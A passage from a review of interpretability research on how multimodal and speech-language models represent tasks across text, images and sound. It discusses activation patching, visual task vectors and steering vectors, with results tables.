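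The swaps make the low overlap look less significant. If components chosen from picture runs can process the question in text runs, the model has several components that can do this, and which ones are selected may depend on small differences in score. Davidson and colleagues' short lists of heads for instructions and demonstrations had the same weakness. The separation is much clearer at the list or picture, where both the overlap and the swap show it.

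In the experiment, every question was typed, and only the content changed from text to a picture. The results therefore show that a typed prompt works in much the same way on either kind of content, but they don't cover prompts that are themselves pictures. A photographed instruction would enter through the image tokens, where the processing differs most, and could join the shared part of the computation only later.

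Timing may also explain part of the modality gap. Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens became more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers, after information from them had passed to the question tokens. So they ran each picture through the model, saved the image tokens' activations from a later layer, and inserted them into an earlier layer in a second run. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for recalling facts in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for judging mood in Pixtral.

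They chose the best pair of layers after trying many, which can inflate a gain, and a second run gives the model extra computation. But the same procedure with text tokens gave a smaller gain in about 79% of cases, so these advantages don't fully explain the gain. It is less certain that the image tokens had to become more like text. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors can enter a model already resembling text activations from its middle layers. If that happened here, the similarity within each layer would rise partly because the text tokens became more like the image tokens.

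Together, the evidence from circuits and transferred vectors suggests that the models first process words and pictures with different components, but that the later steps, which determine what to do and produce an answer, can use information from either.

### A model without language and a model without vision

Compact task representations don't depend on language. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (2024), Hojel, Bai and colleagues studied MAE-VQGAN, an image model that fills in the missing quarter of a two-by-two grid. The top row is a purely visual demonstration, showing a picture before and after a change, such as from grey to colour. The bottom row has a new picture and a blank, which the model fills in by applying the same change.

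The researchers averaged the outputs of attention heads over many prompts for each task. They then removed the example pair and searched for a set of places in the network where inserting these averages would still make the model do the task. The table compares the result with that of an ordinary prompt.

| Task | Example pair in the prompt | Inserted averages |
|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background (higher is better) | 0.338 | 0.353 |
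| Brightening a dark picture (error) | 0.685 | 0.458 |
| Adding colour (error) | 0.618 | 0.453 |
| Filling in a missing area (error) | 0.550 | 0.480 |

The inserted averages did better than a single example pair, which is a weak baseline, partly because they contained information from many examples and because the search tried thousands of combinations on pictures with known answers. The important result is that the model performed the tasks at all without a demonstration.

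These task vectors were also more spread out than those in language models, where one vector at one position can be enough. Inserting the averages only in the encoder, which processes the visible pictures, gave scores of 0.09 to 0.14 for separating objects. Inserting them only in the decoder, which fills in the blank, gave 0.29 to 0.34, close to the full result. Visual demonstrations can evidently set a task without being put into words, so a vision-language model learning from labelled pictures need not first express the rule in language.

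In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) studied the opposite case, models trained only on text. They gave captions to Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They then compared the models' activations with those of DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, and BEATs, an encoder trained only on sound.

Activations from different models have different dimensions, so the researchers compared neighbours instead. For every caption $i$, they found the $k$ captions with the most similar activations in the language model, $N_k(i)$, and the $k$ items whose pictures were most similar in the image encoder, $N'_k(i)$. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

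$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

With ten neighbours, three in common would give 0.3 for that caption.

In Qwen3-32B, adding the word "see" to the prompt made the model's activations match the image encoder's more closely and the sound encoder's less closely, and "hear" did the reverse. This happened only when the model wrote a 128-token continuation and the researchers averaged the activations over it. When they measured the activations from reading the prompt and caption alone, adding either word reduced the match.

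The written continuation explains most of this. Without a cue, the model continued a caption naming the dish nasi goreng Pattaya by writing about where the dish comes from, and the nearest captions included ones about a lizard and a cultural centre. When told to imagine seeing the dish, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the nearest captions were about food. Removing the sensory words from such texts lowered the scores. Adding random visual words to the captions also lowered them, so the description had to fit the scene.

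The cue therefore leads the model to write down more of what it has learned about how things look, and texts about similar-looking things then have similar activations. This shows that a model learns from text alone many of the relations between things that can be seen or heard, but not that it processes text as an image encoder would. Those learned relations may be why a simple linear map was enough to connect an image encoder to GPT-J in Merullo and colleagues' experiments. The practical benefit of the cue was small. When Qwen3-14B answered questions about pictures from captions, a cue to imagine the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

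### Sound

The evidence for sound is much thinner. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) looked for task directions in Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. They paired the same recordings with typed requests either to transcribe or to do other tasks, such as summarising or translating. They took the difference between the average last-token activations for the two kinds of request as a direction for transcription, and added it in one layer. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on English audiobooks, in percent.

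| Vector added | No typed request | Typed request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239.9 | 4.18 |
| Random | 196.7 | 4.31 |
| Transcription | 8.35 | 3.75 |

The direction produced most of the typed request's effect on its own, and slightly improved results when used with the request. It also worked on recordings from a different collection. Without a typed request, a common failure was to transcribe the speech correctly and then keep writing, so the direction seems to have conveyed the task but not when to stop.

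This closely resembles the results for text, but it doesn't test whether speech can act as a prompt through the same mechanism, because the recordings were content and the directions came from typed instructions. Baroudi and colleagues came a little closer to crossing modalities in a second experiment. They computed a direction for the alphabet of the reply entirely from typed translation requests, then applied it while the models transcribed speech. In Phi-4-Multimodal, it reduced the character error rate for Russian from 91.4% to 62.2%, mainly by getting the model to write in Cyrillic. For Arabic, it reduced errors in Qwen2-Audio but not in Phi-4-Multimodal.

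Lin and colleagues changed how models labelled recordings by shifting feed-forward units by an amount computed from text alone. They selected units that were specific to a label in both recordings and text. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, shifting these units produced the chosen label more often than shifting random units did for 35 of 48 labels, which covered emotions, animal sounds, languages and the speaker's gender. Steering could make Qwen2.5-Omni report "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without steering and 45% with the most effective random set of units.

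The models also needed these units. Switching off about 1,600 of them in Qwen2.5-Omni reduced its ability to recognise emotions, but its accuracy on the other tasks held up until the researchers had switched off about 72,000. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, steering worked for only 7 of 24 labels. That model also receives a written transcript, which may matter for recognising languages, but the transcript can't explain the weak results for animal sounds.

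Recognising an angry voice is different from following a spoken instruction, and neither Baroudi and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues took a vector from a spoken instruction. To test spoken instructions directly, researchers could play the model a recording of someone saying "translate this into French", save the activation at the end of the request, and insert it while the model processes a typed sentence with no instruction. If the model translated the sentence, the spoken request would have produced a task representation that also works for text.
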